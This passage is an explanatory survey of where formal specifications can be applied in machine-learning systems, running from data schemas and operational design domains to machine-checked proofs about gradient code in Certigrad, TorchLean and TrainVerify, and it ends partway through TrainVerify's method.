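# Where formal specifications can be applied in a machine-learning system

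## What a formal specification is and where one could apply

A formal specification is a statement in mathematics or logic of what a component or system must do, precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers write them for aircraft software, compilers, cryptographic libraries and computer chips. They can then verify the product by proving that it meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Machine learning complicates this because no programmer writes the central part of the system. Instead, a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until a formula containing them gives good answers on a collection of examples. The resulting mapping from inputs to outputs is called a learned function.

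### What a verifier needs

Verification takes three inputs, which Seshia, Desai and colleagues label S, E and Φ (phi) in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. S is the system being verified, E is a model of its environment, and Φ is the property that S must have in that environment. The verifier is a program that combines S with E and returns either a proof that Φ holds or a counterexample, which is a concrete case where Φ fails. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues add a third result, "unknown", for when the verifier runs out of time.

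In a car with automatic emergency braking, the system S consists of the camera, the obstacle-detection software, the brake controller and the car's mechanics. The environment model E describes where other road users may appear and how fast they may move. The property Φ requires a minimum distance from every obstacle while the car is moving. Any proof that the car satisfies Φ depends on the assumptions in E. If E assumes that pedestrians never move faster than walking speed, the proof does not cover someone who runs into the road.

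For a single function that computes an output and stops, Φ usually takes a simpler form:

for all x, y: if P(x) then Q(x, y)

Here x is the input and y is the function's output for x. The precondition, P, defines which inputs are allowed, and the postcondition, Q, defines how the output must relate to the input. If P is false for an input, the specification places no requirement on the function.

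A routine that sorts a list of numbers fits this form neatly. P allows any finite list, and Q takes two lines:

- y is in order: y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ
- y is a rearrangement of x: every number occurs in y exactly as often as in x

For each input, exactly one list satisfies both lines, so this specification is complete, meaning that it determines the correct output for every allowed input. It does not prescribe a method, so a neural network trained to sort would have to satisfy the same two lines as a textbook algorithm.

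Now let x be a camera image, a grid of pixel values, and let y be "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Q would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which grids show a person, including a person half hidden by a van, in the rain or in a carnival costume. Nobody can write that definition. Seshia and colleagues call a specification for a task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible" to write, and Bollig (2026) adds in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write it would probably not need the network.

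Plenty of hand-written software has no complete specification either. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the verification company Galois, counts compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (minimal operating-system cores) as favourable cases, and web browsers and word processors as hopeless for now. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of the PDF file format, and the result matched neither how real PDF readers behave nor the engineers' own idea of correct behaviour. Learned perception is an extreme case of this common difficulty, because a standards committee could in principle decide what counts as a PDF but could not decide which pixels show a person.

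### Complete and partial specifications

A partial specification rules out some wrong behaviour but does not fully determine the right output. The sorting specification becomes partial if its second line is deleted. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list then passes, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

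Experts overlook missing requirements too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two arrays share. It required every returned element to occur in both arrays and no element to appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list also satisfies it, because no clause required the result to include the shared elements. Changing one "if … then" to "if and only if" fixed the specification.

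Other specifications are partial on purpose. For a model that decides on loan applications, Seshia and colleagues suggest a monotonicity property: where two applicants differ only in income and the lower earner gets the loan, the higher earner should get it too. In symbols, with f for the model and ⪯ for "ranks no higher than":

for all x₁, x₂: if x₁ ⪯ x₂ then f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂)

The formula compares two inputs, so it does not fit the single-input pattern of P and Q, but it is just as checkable. It does not define who deserves a loan, and a model that refuses everyone satisfies it. However, we can use it to catch a model that penalises people for earning more, without having to define creditworthiness.

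### Proof, test and runtime check

There is more than one way to use a specification once it exists. Lahiri separates tests, which check it on finitely many inputs, from runtime checks, which evaluate it on every execution as it happens, and from proofs, which cover all possible inputs. A tiny network from Bollig's lecture notes makes the difference visible. It takes two numbers a and b, computes three intermediate values, and combines them:

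h₁ = max(0, 0.33a + 0.2b)

h₂ = max(0, −0.1a + 1.13b)

h₃ = max(0, 1.03a − 1.03b)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

The output is 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), both close to the larger of the two inputs. Suppose the specification requires y to be within 0.1 of the larger input for all a and b between 0 and 10. Both pairs would pass as tests, but (10, 0) violates the specification. Its output is 10.853, because the expression inside h₂ is negative there and the network sets it to zero.

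A verifier would find that corner without anyone having to guess it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes one common method, in which the tool combines the network's equations with the negation of the desired property and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the range. A runtime check is a line of ordinary code that, on each call, computes the larger of a and b, compares it with y and raises an alarm if they differ by too much. It neither searches for counterexamples nor proves the property, so it catches the fault at (10, 0) only when somebody enters (10, 0).

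All of this requires a Q. Even testing the pedestrian detector requires a person to look at the picture and supply the answer, and a labelled test image is in effect a specification for a single input.

### Two gaps

A specification can differ from what people want, and the running system can differ from what the specification requires. The second difference is called the specification-implementation gap. Rounding can cause it, because exact verifiers for neural networks typically reason about real numbers, as Urban and Miné note, while a computer rounds its results. Suppose an output must stay above zero, and its smallest value in exact arithmetic is one billionth. A proof that the output stays above zero is then correct for exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can still push the computed value below zero. Some of the faster, approximate methods in their review do account for rounding.

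The world-specification gap is the difference between what the specification demands and what people want in the world. Amster and colleagues describe a routine that should remove the first element of an array. Because of one wrong index, its formal contract requires the result to be everything except the last element. The contract is complete, since it fixes a single output for every non-empty array, yet code can provably satisfy it while removing the wrong element every time. Their benchmark contains 182 mismatched pairs of an English requirement and a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification. This shows that a verifier cannot detect such mismatches, but not how often they occur in practice, because the researchers selected the pairs to pass.

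The names of the two gaps come from an essay, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, which holds that proof closes the first and leaves the second open. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) divides the same distance into four gaps and reaches the compatible conclusion that verification against the specification closes only one. It relies on human approval to judge whether the specification matches the wish, and on evidence from the running system to judge whether the assumed surroundings match the real ones. Formal mathematics is an exception. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) observes that when the task is to check a proof inside a fixed formal system, the rules of that system are the whole of the relevant world, so there is hardly any model of reality to get wrong.

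### The parts of a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is built in stages, and each stage produces a different kind of object that a specification can describe. The first is the data, often a table with one row per example and a column for the right answer. A specification for the table can constrain its rows and cells, for example by requiring that every age lie between 0 and 120 and that no customer number occur twice. Because the table is finite, a program can check the specification completely by reading every row.

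Ordinary programs then clean the table and run the training. Like other software, they can be specified with preconditions and postconditions. Urban and Miné call the cleaning code the most fragile in the pipeline because people treat it as single-use, test it poorly, and may never notice a mistake, since the end result still looks plausible. One such mistake is data leakage, in which information from the examples reserved for the final test reaches the training and makes the test score too high. A specification can forbid it exactly by requiring that no value used in training depend on a reserved row.

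The training code implements a training algorithm, and correctness means something different for each. The code is correct if it computes what the algorithm prescribes. The algorithm usually chooses the starting weights and the order of the examples at random, so two runs on the same table can produce different models. Statements about the algorithm therefore concern probabilities, such as how much the probability of any given result may change when one person's record is removed from the table.

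What the algorithm tries to make small is the training objective. In the standard case this is a numerical function of the weights w, the average error over the m training examples:

L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

where ℓ measures how badly the model with weights w does on example i. The formula is perfectly precise, and it is tempting to regard it as the specification of the model. But it is a score and sets no pass mark. It ranks one set of weights above another, and a low value guarantees nothing about inputs outside the table.

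Training produces a model, which is a numerical function with fixed weights. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) writes out a small one as a program of about a dozen lines, nearly all of which multiply, add or replace negative values with zero. Statements about a trained model range over its inputs, as in the example of the network that picks the larger number.

A deployed model is part of a running process, so statements about it can concern the order and timing of events, such as "no payment goes out before an approval comes in". A runtime monitor, which is ordinary code that checks a condition while the system runs and reacts when the condition fails, can enforce many of these statements. The whole system may also form a closed loop, in which the model, the machine it steers and the surroundings each produce output that becomes the next one's input. The model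 of the environment, E, is indispensable in a closed loop. Engineers can often state precisely what the whole loop must do, even if its perception component has no specification.

### Where researchers have applied formal methods

Researchers have not spread their effort evenly over these parts. When Urban and Miné reviewed the field in 2021, the large majority of methods verified trained neural networks. The work they found on training had one narrow goal, making models that resist small changes to their inputs. For data preparation they found only two analyses, a published one that detects input data a program never uses and an unpublished one that infers what a program assumes about its data. Ease of specification cannot explain this imbalance, since a cleaning script is far easier to specify than an image classifier. How uneven the effort looks also depends somewhat on which work one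 counts. Seshia and colleagues had already cited a project that found errors in training software using interactive theorem proving, in which a person and a computer build a proof together, but the 2021 review's account of the training phase does not include it.

Later surveys report much the same. Dolcetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most research on verifying neural networks concerns trained models, and that few approaches cover the whole pipeline, especially the data-processing step. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, published in February 2026, sorted 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 into eight categories, nearly all of them ways to check a model or to supervise it while it runs. They identified integration with training as a gap. Their review is weaker evidence about data preparation than it appears, because their search required terms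 such as "safety-critical" and they excluded papers that did not apply formal methods directly to machine-learning systems. A study of cleaning scripts was therefore unlikely to be included.

Data preparation has seen some progress since 2021. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors, across 30 scientific fields, and describes two tools that look for leakage in code without running it. One, from 2022, detects three types of leakage with 92.9% accuracy. The other, which Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban published in 2024, tracks which of a program's data are for training and which are for testing, and reaches 93% precision. This means about seven in a hundred of its alarms are false, but precision does not measure how many leaks the tool misses.

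## Training data: table schemas and requirements on driving images

Leakage tools inspect the programs that handle data, but engineers can also write a specification for the data itself. A few lines of specification rule out many common errors in a table of loan applications, but developers of safety-critical systems report that they do not know what to require of the images used to train a pedestrian detector.

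### A schema for a loan table

A schema is a list of constraints on the columns of a table. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google uses to check data against schemas before training on it. Hundreds of product teams ran the system on several petabytes of data a day.

The system computes summary statistics for each column of an existing table and proposes a schema that fits them. An engineer then reviews the proposal and corrects it. For a table of past loans, the result might look like this:

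- age: a whole number from 18 to 120, present in every row
- income: a number, zero or more, present in at least 95% of rows
- employment: "employed", "self-employed", "unemployed" or "retired"
- repaid: "yes" or "no", present in every row

The last column is the label, meaning the answer that the model should learn to predict. The line on age amounts to a formula over the rows:

for all rows r: 18 ≤ age(r) ≤ 120

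Suppose a clerk types an extra zero and a 43-year-old's age becomes 430. The formula is false for that row, so the system raises an alert for the age column. An engineer then decides whether the data or the schema is wrong, and in this case it is the data. If the bank had started lending to students and "student" appeared under employment, the schema would be out of date, and the engineer would add the new value. Human review also matters when the schema is first proposed, because the schema treats the values in the first table as normal. If that table contains the misspelling "emploied", the schema will allow it unless someone notices.

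If every label were swapped, so that borrowers who repaid had a "no" and defaulters had a "yes", every row would still pass, and a model trained on the table would learn to recommend the wrong applicants. The schema only requires each label to be "yes" or "no". The label can't be checked for correctness within the table, which has no other record of whether the borrower repaid.

A further kind of constraint might catch the swap. The schema can limit how far a column drifts between one batch of data and the next, or between the training data and the data that the deployed model receives. For a column with a fixed list of values, the distance is the largest change in the share of any single value v:

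d(p, q) = max over v of |p(v) − q(v)|

If 90% of borrowers repaid in last month's batch and the swap reduces that share to 10% in this month's, the distance is 0.8, which would exceed any sensible limit. But if half of the borrowers repaid, the swap leaves the shares unchanged. If the labels were wrong from the start, there is no correct batch to compare them with.

Google's deployment uncovered errors that do not necessarily stop a training run. One team used machine learning to improve how its apps collected customer feedback. The check found values in one column of the live data that never occurred in the training data. Separate programs prepared the two datasets, and one wrote the strings in lower case while the other capitalised words inside them. The model treated the two spellings as unrelated values, so what it had learned about one did not carry over to the other. Converting the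 training strings to lower case measurably improved the model. Another team, which was moving to a new machine-learning platform, found that many of its training rows lacked some columns and traced this to a bug in the program that generated the rows.

The system's builders chose these cases, so the cases show what a schema can catch but not how much it misses. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large technology company needed schema checks but still had many problems with corrupted data in its pipelines. The paper's own method averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one, so a larger share of its alarms pointed to real faults.

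Row-by-row checks also work on other data with a fixed format, such as the tokens (word fragments) used to train a language model and the masks that mark which tokens count towards the training error. A schema does not record how the data was produced, and Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, find the same omission in released scientific datasets.

### Rows and distributions

A single row with an age of 430 is enough to violate a limit on age, but checking a limit on drift requires a statistic of the whole table, such as the share of self-employed applicants. A program can compute this share exactly, but the table is usually a sample, and the bank cares about the population from which its future applicants will come. If 12% of that population is self-employed, about 95% of random samples of 1,000 people will contain between about 100 and 140 self-employed people. A share of 11% or 13%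 is therefore weak evidence of any change, and the check will sometimes be wrong wherever the engineer sets the limit.

The mix can also be wrong when every row is right. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The vendor has promised 90% accuracy in Germany, and two testers check the promise with 1,000 correctly labelled pictures each. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%, so the same classifier passes one test and fails the other. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives

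(4/7) · 95% + (3/7) · 85% ≈ 90.7%

Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results, but only if they knew the ratio, which they could not have learned from inspecting their pictures.

An engineer also learns less from a violated distribution requirement than from a violated row requirement. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies on monitoring deployed models, describes a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the drift alert goes off. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should do nothing. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the column, in which case somebody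 has to repair the pipeline. The numbers in the column are compatible with all three explanations, so the engineer has to look at error logs, campaign dates and the market.

### Specifying data that nobody has seen

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, puts the data into the verification problem itself. She writes the classical problem, which Seshia and colleagues state with S, E and Φ, as E, M ⊨ P (in the environment E, the system M satisfies the property P). For a trained model, Wing replaces the environment with data:

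D, M ⊨ P

M is now the model, and P is a property such as accuracy, fairness or privacy (for instance, a limit on how much one person's record may influence the result). D covers both the available data, which engineers use to train and test the model, and the unseen data that the model will have to handle later. A program can read the available data from a file, but the unseen data do not exist yet, so engineers can only describe them, for example as a probability distribution with a stated mean and variance, or as a random process that generates inputs. Wing points out that large real-world datasets may fit no common statistical model, or may need thousands of parameters.

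Traditional verification proves a property for all inputs. Wing rejects extending this to a proof over all distributions, because a model is only meant to work for those that arise in the real world. Suppose P limits the average error to 5%, and the loan model is wrong about one possible applicant. Under a distribution that consists of that applicant alone, the average error is 100%, so only a model that never errs could satisfy P for all distributions.

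D therefore has to pick out a class of distributions. Say the loan model errs on 4% of employed applicants and 12% of self-employed ones, and let s be the self-employed share in a population of only these two groups. The average error is then

0.04 · (1 − s) + 0.12 · s = 0.04 + 0.08 · s

If D allows any s between 0.05 and 0.30, the average error lies between 4.4% and 6.4%, so the property "average error below 7%" holds for the whole class. This proof assumes that future applicants within each group resemble past ones. A recession that changes which self-employed people apply for loans would break that assumption even if s stayed the same.

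Wing asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?" The assumptions about unseen data are probably the same ones used to build the model, so checking the model against them is close to circular. She suggests validating D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step. The 2021 version of *Trustworthy AI* adds an example in which Mandal and colleagues adapted a learning algorithm to find a classifier that is fair over a class of distributions. For a loan table, someone can at least list the columns over which such a class might range, but a camera image has no column for "wet road" or "half-hidden cyclist" unless a person adds one.

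### What developers say about driving data

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about safety-critical machine learning. Eight worked for five companies, in telecommunications, car manufacturing, automated driving, industrial cameras and machine learning for small devices. The other two were academic researchers with industry experience. The paper sorts the answers into 17 challenges in six groups: missing guidelines for selecting data, unclear design domains, unsuitable safety standards, missing conditions for runtime checks, poor insight into models' decisions, and the computing cost of monitoring.

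Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be or criteria for when it was complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" and had the same question about rain and snow. Another had been required to collect data in varying weather conditions but could not tell what that meant. A requirement that images contain a road did not specify what kind of road. Without better guidance, teams selected data by undocumented habit and trial and error.

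A team could require 20% of its images to show night scenes, and once someone had labelled the images by time of day, a program could check this as easily as it checks ages. But the interviewees had no grounds for choosing 20% over 5%, and no way to know whether night, rain and snow were the right things to count. A quota would have given them a specification they could check, but it would not have helped them learn what the detector needs.

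Three interviewees attributed the problem to an unclear operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as weather, roads and speeds) in which a system is meant to work. Heyn and colleagues list as a separate challenge that this domain depends on the data available, although one would expect a team to define the domain first and then collect data to match. A team whose recordings all come from dry summer roads may end up declaring dry summer roads to be the domain, so that the data meet the requirement automatically.

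Five interviewees said that safety standards gave little help. One said that ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a development process for software. Another said there was no guidance on whether data are representative.

The interviewees had similar difficulty with runtime monitors. Five could not decide which metrics or thresholds should trigger one. Many models output a confidence score, but nobody knew how a given score relates to the chance of an error. Four could not see the model's inner workings, so they could not determine how it might fail. In one case, the supplier withheld the details for commercial reasons.

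Monitors also use scarce memory and computing time in a car, and a second check on each detection rejects some correct ones. One interviewee objected that companies were moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which would make requirements on the training data necessary again.

Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, and contacts at the companies proposed the participants. Five of the eight quotations about monitors come from one person, who worked on automated driving. Still, the study describes where people get stuck specifically enough to compare with what researchers have proposed since.

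### Design domains as data requirements

One of the interviewees assumed that a design domain "translates into data requirements". Existing standards describe such domains mostly in natural language, which a program cannot check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a machine-readable version written in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, and follows the list of driving conditions in ISO 34503. Its template allows lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres and speed limits from 0 to 30. When given a speed limit of 31, the program rejected the file and printed the violated constraint.

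This is the same check as for the loan table, applied to the description of the domain rather than to a road or an image. The same file records "clear lane marking" as true or false, and a program can confirm that the entry is one or the other. Whether a particular worn line counts as clear again depends on the pixels. Skoglund and colleagues leave the link to runtime checks and test generation for later work.

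A machine-readable domain also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. If the file has no entry for hail, a restrictive reading puts hail outside the domain and a permissive reading puts it inside. The ASAM OpenODD format supports both, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that engineers can choose between them for each attribute. The choice greatly affects data collection because, with a permissive domain, the team must cover conditions that nobody thought of.

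Several groups have tried to derive dataset requirements from the domain. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) adds a "data design domain" to the development process, which calls for data from different speeds, traffic densities and times of day, as well as from traffic jams and emergencies. This list doesn't answer the interviewees' question of how much data to include.

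Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, wanted driving data for trucks and trams in cities. To check how well existing recordings covered this domain, they matched the GPS tracks of two public datasets to roads on the volunteer-maintained map OpenStreetMap. The widely used nuScenes dataset contained four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, recorded from a truck, contained ten. Within ten kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt, they found 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings, where they could send a truck to record.

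The method works for anything that appears on a map. Kroth and colleagues rate roads and the vehicle's own equipment as very easy to plan for, weather as moderately easy, and construction sites and other road users as hard. Pedestrians, which the detector is meant to find, are in the hard group and appear in the data by chance. Recording continues until coverage is "adequate", but the method sets no numerical threshold, so it does not provide the completeness criterion that Heyn's interviewees lacked.

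A domain of this kind is a set of allowed conditions, whereas Wing's D can be a distribution over them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires inputs both to lie within the domain and to fit the distribution considered during training. A night-time image can lie within the domain but not fit the distribution if the training set was nearly all daylight.

Wiesbrock proposes writing the distribution down. Engineers list everything that can occur in the domain, state how often each option occurs by itself, and describe dependencies as functions, for example that temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then computes a joint probability distribution that fits these statements. Engineers can draw test cases from it in realistic proportions and check whether a training set has the same balance. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains.

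This answers the question about darkness: dark scenes should be as common in the data as they are on the route. Matching the route's frequencies works better for testing average accuracy than for training. If a child runs onto the track in one of every 100,000 scenes, a proportionate set of 100,000 scenes will contain about one such case, and a team may well want hundreds. Someone also has to estimate the frequencies, so Wing's question about trusting D applies to each of them.

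Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go in the opposite direction and compute the domain from recordings. Each recorded situation is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude and speed. Around the i-th point they place a function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance, and they combine all N functions into one score:

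α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

The method classifies a new situation x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. The researchers tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there, compared with 79% for one part and 74% for the other when every point was accepted. But the method identified only 46% to 66% of the points that belonged, depending on the part and the threshold, because the recordings did not cover large regions of the true domain.

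Christensen and colleagues deliberately base the domain on the available data, a dependence that Heyn's interviewees complained about, and measure the drawbacks. They state that the resulting domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes dangerous situations that occur in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

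None of these domain descriptions ensures that the labels are right, a weakness they share with the loan schema. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) addresses the instructions for the people who label the images. Car makers and labelling firms first agree on the purpose, the list of object classes and the quality checks, such as a weekly audit of 10% of the labels. They then write requirements for normal cases, difficult cases and cases that labellers should exclude. A difficult case might be a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window, which labellers must not count as a person.

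These requirements are written in ordinary sentences, so a person has to judge whether a label meets them. Peng and colleagues tried the template on one automotive case and compared it with 18 known types of labelling error. They conclude that it addresses root causes such as vague instructions, but their preliminary evaluation did not measure whether labellers who follow the template make fewer mistakes.

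## Training code: proofs about gradients and distributed training

Training code is much easier to specify than the images and labels a model learns from, because the code performs a calculation that mathematics already defines.

The central part of the calculation is the gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the model's error rises as that weight rises. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Take a model with a single weight that predicts w · x, and measure its error on one example by the squared difference:

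ℓ(w) = (w · x − y)²

Calculus gives the gradient 2x(w · x − y). With x = 3, y = 6 and w = 1, this is 2 · 3 · (3 − 6) = −18, so raising w lowers the error. Code that returns any other number is wrong. The formula determines the correct gradient for every weight and example, including examples with false labels, so it is a complete specification, like the two lines for sorting.

Wrong gradients are hard to notice without such a specification. If every gradient is half its proper size, the model still improves, only more slowly. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, point out that noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical trouble can produce the same symptoms as a coding error, so people tend to blame those first. Their example is Theano, a training library then almost ten years old. One user's model kept diverging midway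 through training, and the team needed several experiments to agree that the library was probably at fault. They had not found the cause when the paper appeared.

### Certigrad and the failed proof

Selsam and colleagues built a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a tool for interactive theorem proving in which people can also write programs. They introduce the method with the softplus function, a common ingredient of neural networks:

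softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

Suppose a programmer writes g(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ) for its gradient. At x = 1 this gives 0.269, but the right value is 0.731. At x = 0 the wrong formula and the right one both give 0.5, so a test at zero would pass. The specification covers every x:

for all x: g(x) = softplus′(x)

The programmer now tries to prove this in Lean. Lean replaces g and softplus with their definitions, applies the standard rules for differentiating logarithms and exponentials, and displays what remains to be proved:

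1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The equation holds only at x = 0, so the proof fails. The right-hand side of the equation is the formula the programmer should have written. Once the code uses that formula, the same proof commands succeed.

Certigrad's main theorem applies this idea to whole models, including models that draw random numbers while they compute. The usual way to find a gradient is backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error through each step of the computation. In a model with random draws, every run yields a different error and a different gradient, so the theorem concerns averages:

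E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the model's computation graph (its operations and the values that pass between them), θ is a weight, X stands for the values in one run, and E is the average over the random draws. In words, the average output of backpropagation equals the gradient of the average error.

In a small example, a model adds to θ a random number ε that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error is (θ + ε)². The average error is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ, which is 6 at θ = 3. Backpropagation returns 2(θ + ε), which is either 8 or 4 at θ = 3. The average of these is 6, as the theorem requires.

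The theorem constrains the average result but not the spread. A routine that returned 2(θ + ε) + 1000ε would produce either 1008 or −996. These also average 6, but the routine would be nearly useless for training. The specification is therefore complete only for models without random draws.

Selsam and colleagues also corrected the specification while working on the proof. An early version of the theorem was false because it lacked preconditions, such as that every node in the graph has its own identifier and that certain operations have derivatives. When they wrote a faster version of the routine, they found two further mistakes in the code while trying to prove it correct. To save effort, they assumed the standard facts of calculus as axioms, which is risky. Someone who assumes that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0 can derive 0 = 1, and from there any theorem. Some of the project's early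 axioms did lack conditions. Repairing them added preconditions to the theorem but required no change to the program.

Certigrad took only 7% longer than Google's TensorFlow per pass through the data when both trained a small image model on two processor cores. It reached this speed by using rounded numbers in place of the proof's exact ones and by running the matrix arithmetic in Eigen, an ordinary software library, but the proof doesn't cover either change.

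### TorchLean and the floating-point gap

Engineers commonly train a model in one program, export it to a file and pass the file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the function slightly, so the proof may then be about a different model from the one in use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) removes the conversions by keeping a single computation graph in Lean, which is used to run the model, differentiate it and prove properties of it.

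TorchLean also catches some mistakes before a program runs. Neural networks compute with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape, such as 3 rows by 4 columns. In TorchLean the shape is part of the tensor's type, so Lean rejects a program that multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 5 × 2 one. Many frameworks detect a shape mismatch only during the run, and they may hide it by silently repeating a small tensor to fit a larger one. For example, a program meant to add one correction per class to a table of scores can add the corrections per row by mistake if the table has as many rows as classes, and the result will still have the right shape. TorchLean requires the programmer to write the repetition as an explicit step with its own rules.

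The theorem about backpropagation reads

backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s

where ⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph G computes, D⟦G⟧(x) is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input at x, ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns, and s gives a weight to each output. If the only output is the error and s is 1, the right-hand side is the gradient. The theorem holds for every graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules, so a developer who adds an operation has to prove only the rule for that operation.

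The general theorem covers how the rules combine. In y = x · x + 3x, for example, x occurs three times. At x = 2, these occurrences contribute 2, 2 and 3 to the derivative, and backpropagation must add them to get 7. A routine that overwrote earlier contributions instead of adding to them would apply every rule correctly and still return the wrong gradient.

These proofs are about exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits and have a largest possible size. For example, Lean accepts eˣ/(1 + eˣ) as the gradient of softplus, and at x = 100 its exact value is just below 1. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for the common 32-bit format, so the computer stores "infinity", divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) equals the first one for every real x, so a proof about real numbers applies equally to both.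 In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the second formula returns 1 at x = 100.

George and colleagues respond by interpreting the same graph over several kinds of numbers. They use exact real numbers for the theorem about backpropagation. To prove limits on the accumulated error, they use a second interpretation that computes each operation exactly and then rounds the result. They also model the 32-bit floating-point standard bit by bit, including its infinities, and prove that this model agrees with the second interpretation for basic arithmetic without overflow. They do not prove that any particular processor behaves like the bit-by-bit model.

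TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic is very slow. In one stage of an experiment that trained a controller, it took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long as ordinary Python code, which took about 0.015 seconds.

For speed, TorchLean can instead call kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). They perform the matrix multiplications, convolutions, normalisations and attention steps that take up most of the training time. These kernels are trusted without proof. TorchLean specifies what each kernel should compute, and where developers have only tested that a kernel matches its specification, it lists the match as an assumption.

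The assumption has to be approximate equality, because some kernels add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the order affects rounded sums. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Someone therefore has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, since the mathematics of the gradient does not determine it.

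### TrainVerify: one model on thousands of processors

Large language models do not fit on a single GPU, so training frameworks divide the work among thousands of them. A framework can give different GPUs different examples (data parallelism), different slices of each matrix (tensor parallelism) or different layers (pipeline parallelism), and large runs usually combine all three. Whatever the division, the result should be what one enormous GPU would have computed. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, use this as the specification. They write f for the model as developers define it for a single imaginary device with unlimited memory, and g for the distributed plan:

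for all x: g(x) = f(x)

The plan describes one complete training iteration, including the gradients, the update of the weights and the measurements that engineers watch.

One of their examples uses four GPUs. GPUs 0 and 1 process the first half of the training examples, and GPUs 2 and 3 process the second half. Within each pair, each GPU holds half of a weight matrix and can compute only part of each sum. Suppose GPU 2 gets 17 for some entry of the gradient and GPU 3 gets 53. The correct entry is 70, so the plan needs an "all-reduce", which adds the partial results and gives both GPUs the total. If a faulty condition skips the all-reduce, GPU 2 continues with 17 and GPU 3 with 53. If the all-reduce mistakenly includes all four GPUs, the total also includes results from the other half of the training examples. Neither mistake crashes the run, because the next step still gets a number of the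 expected kind.

Tests often miss such bugs. A distributed run adds numbers in a different order from a single device, so small differences are normal, and a real error can look like one of them. At full scale there is also no single device that could run the model for comparison. TrainVerify needs neither run. It works as follows:

1. It extracts one computation graph for the single-device model and one for the distributed plan, and replaces all numbers with symbols that stand for arbitrary real numbers.
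2. For each tensor in the single-device graph, it looks up the corresponding pieces in the distributed graph and how they combine. The pieces may be copies of the tensor, parts to join end to end or partial results to add.
3. It cuts both graphs into matching stages.
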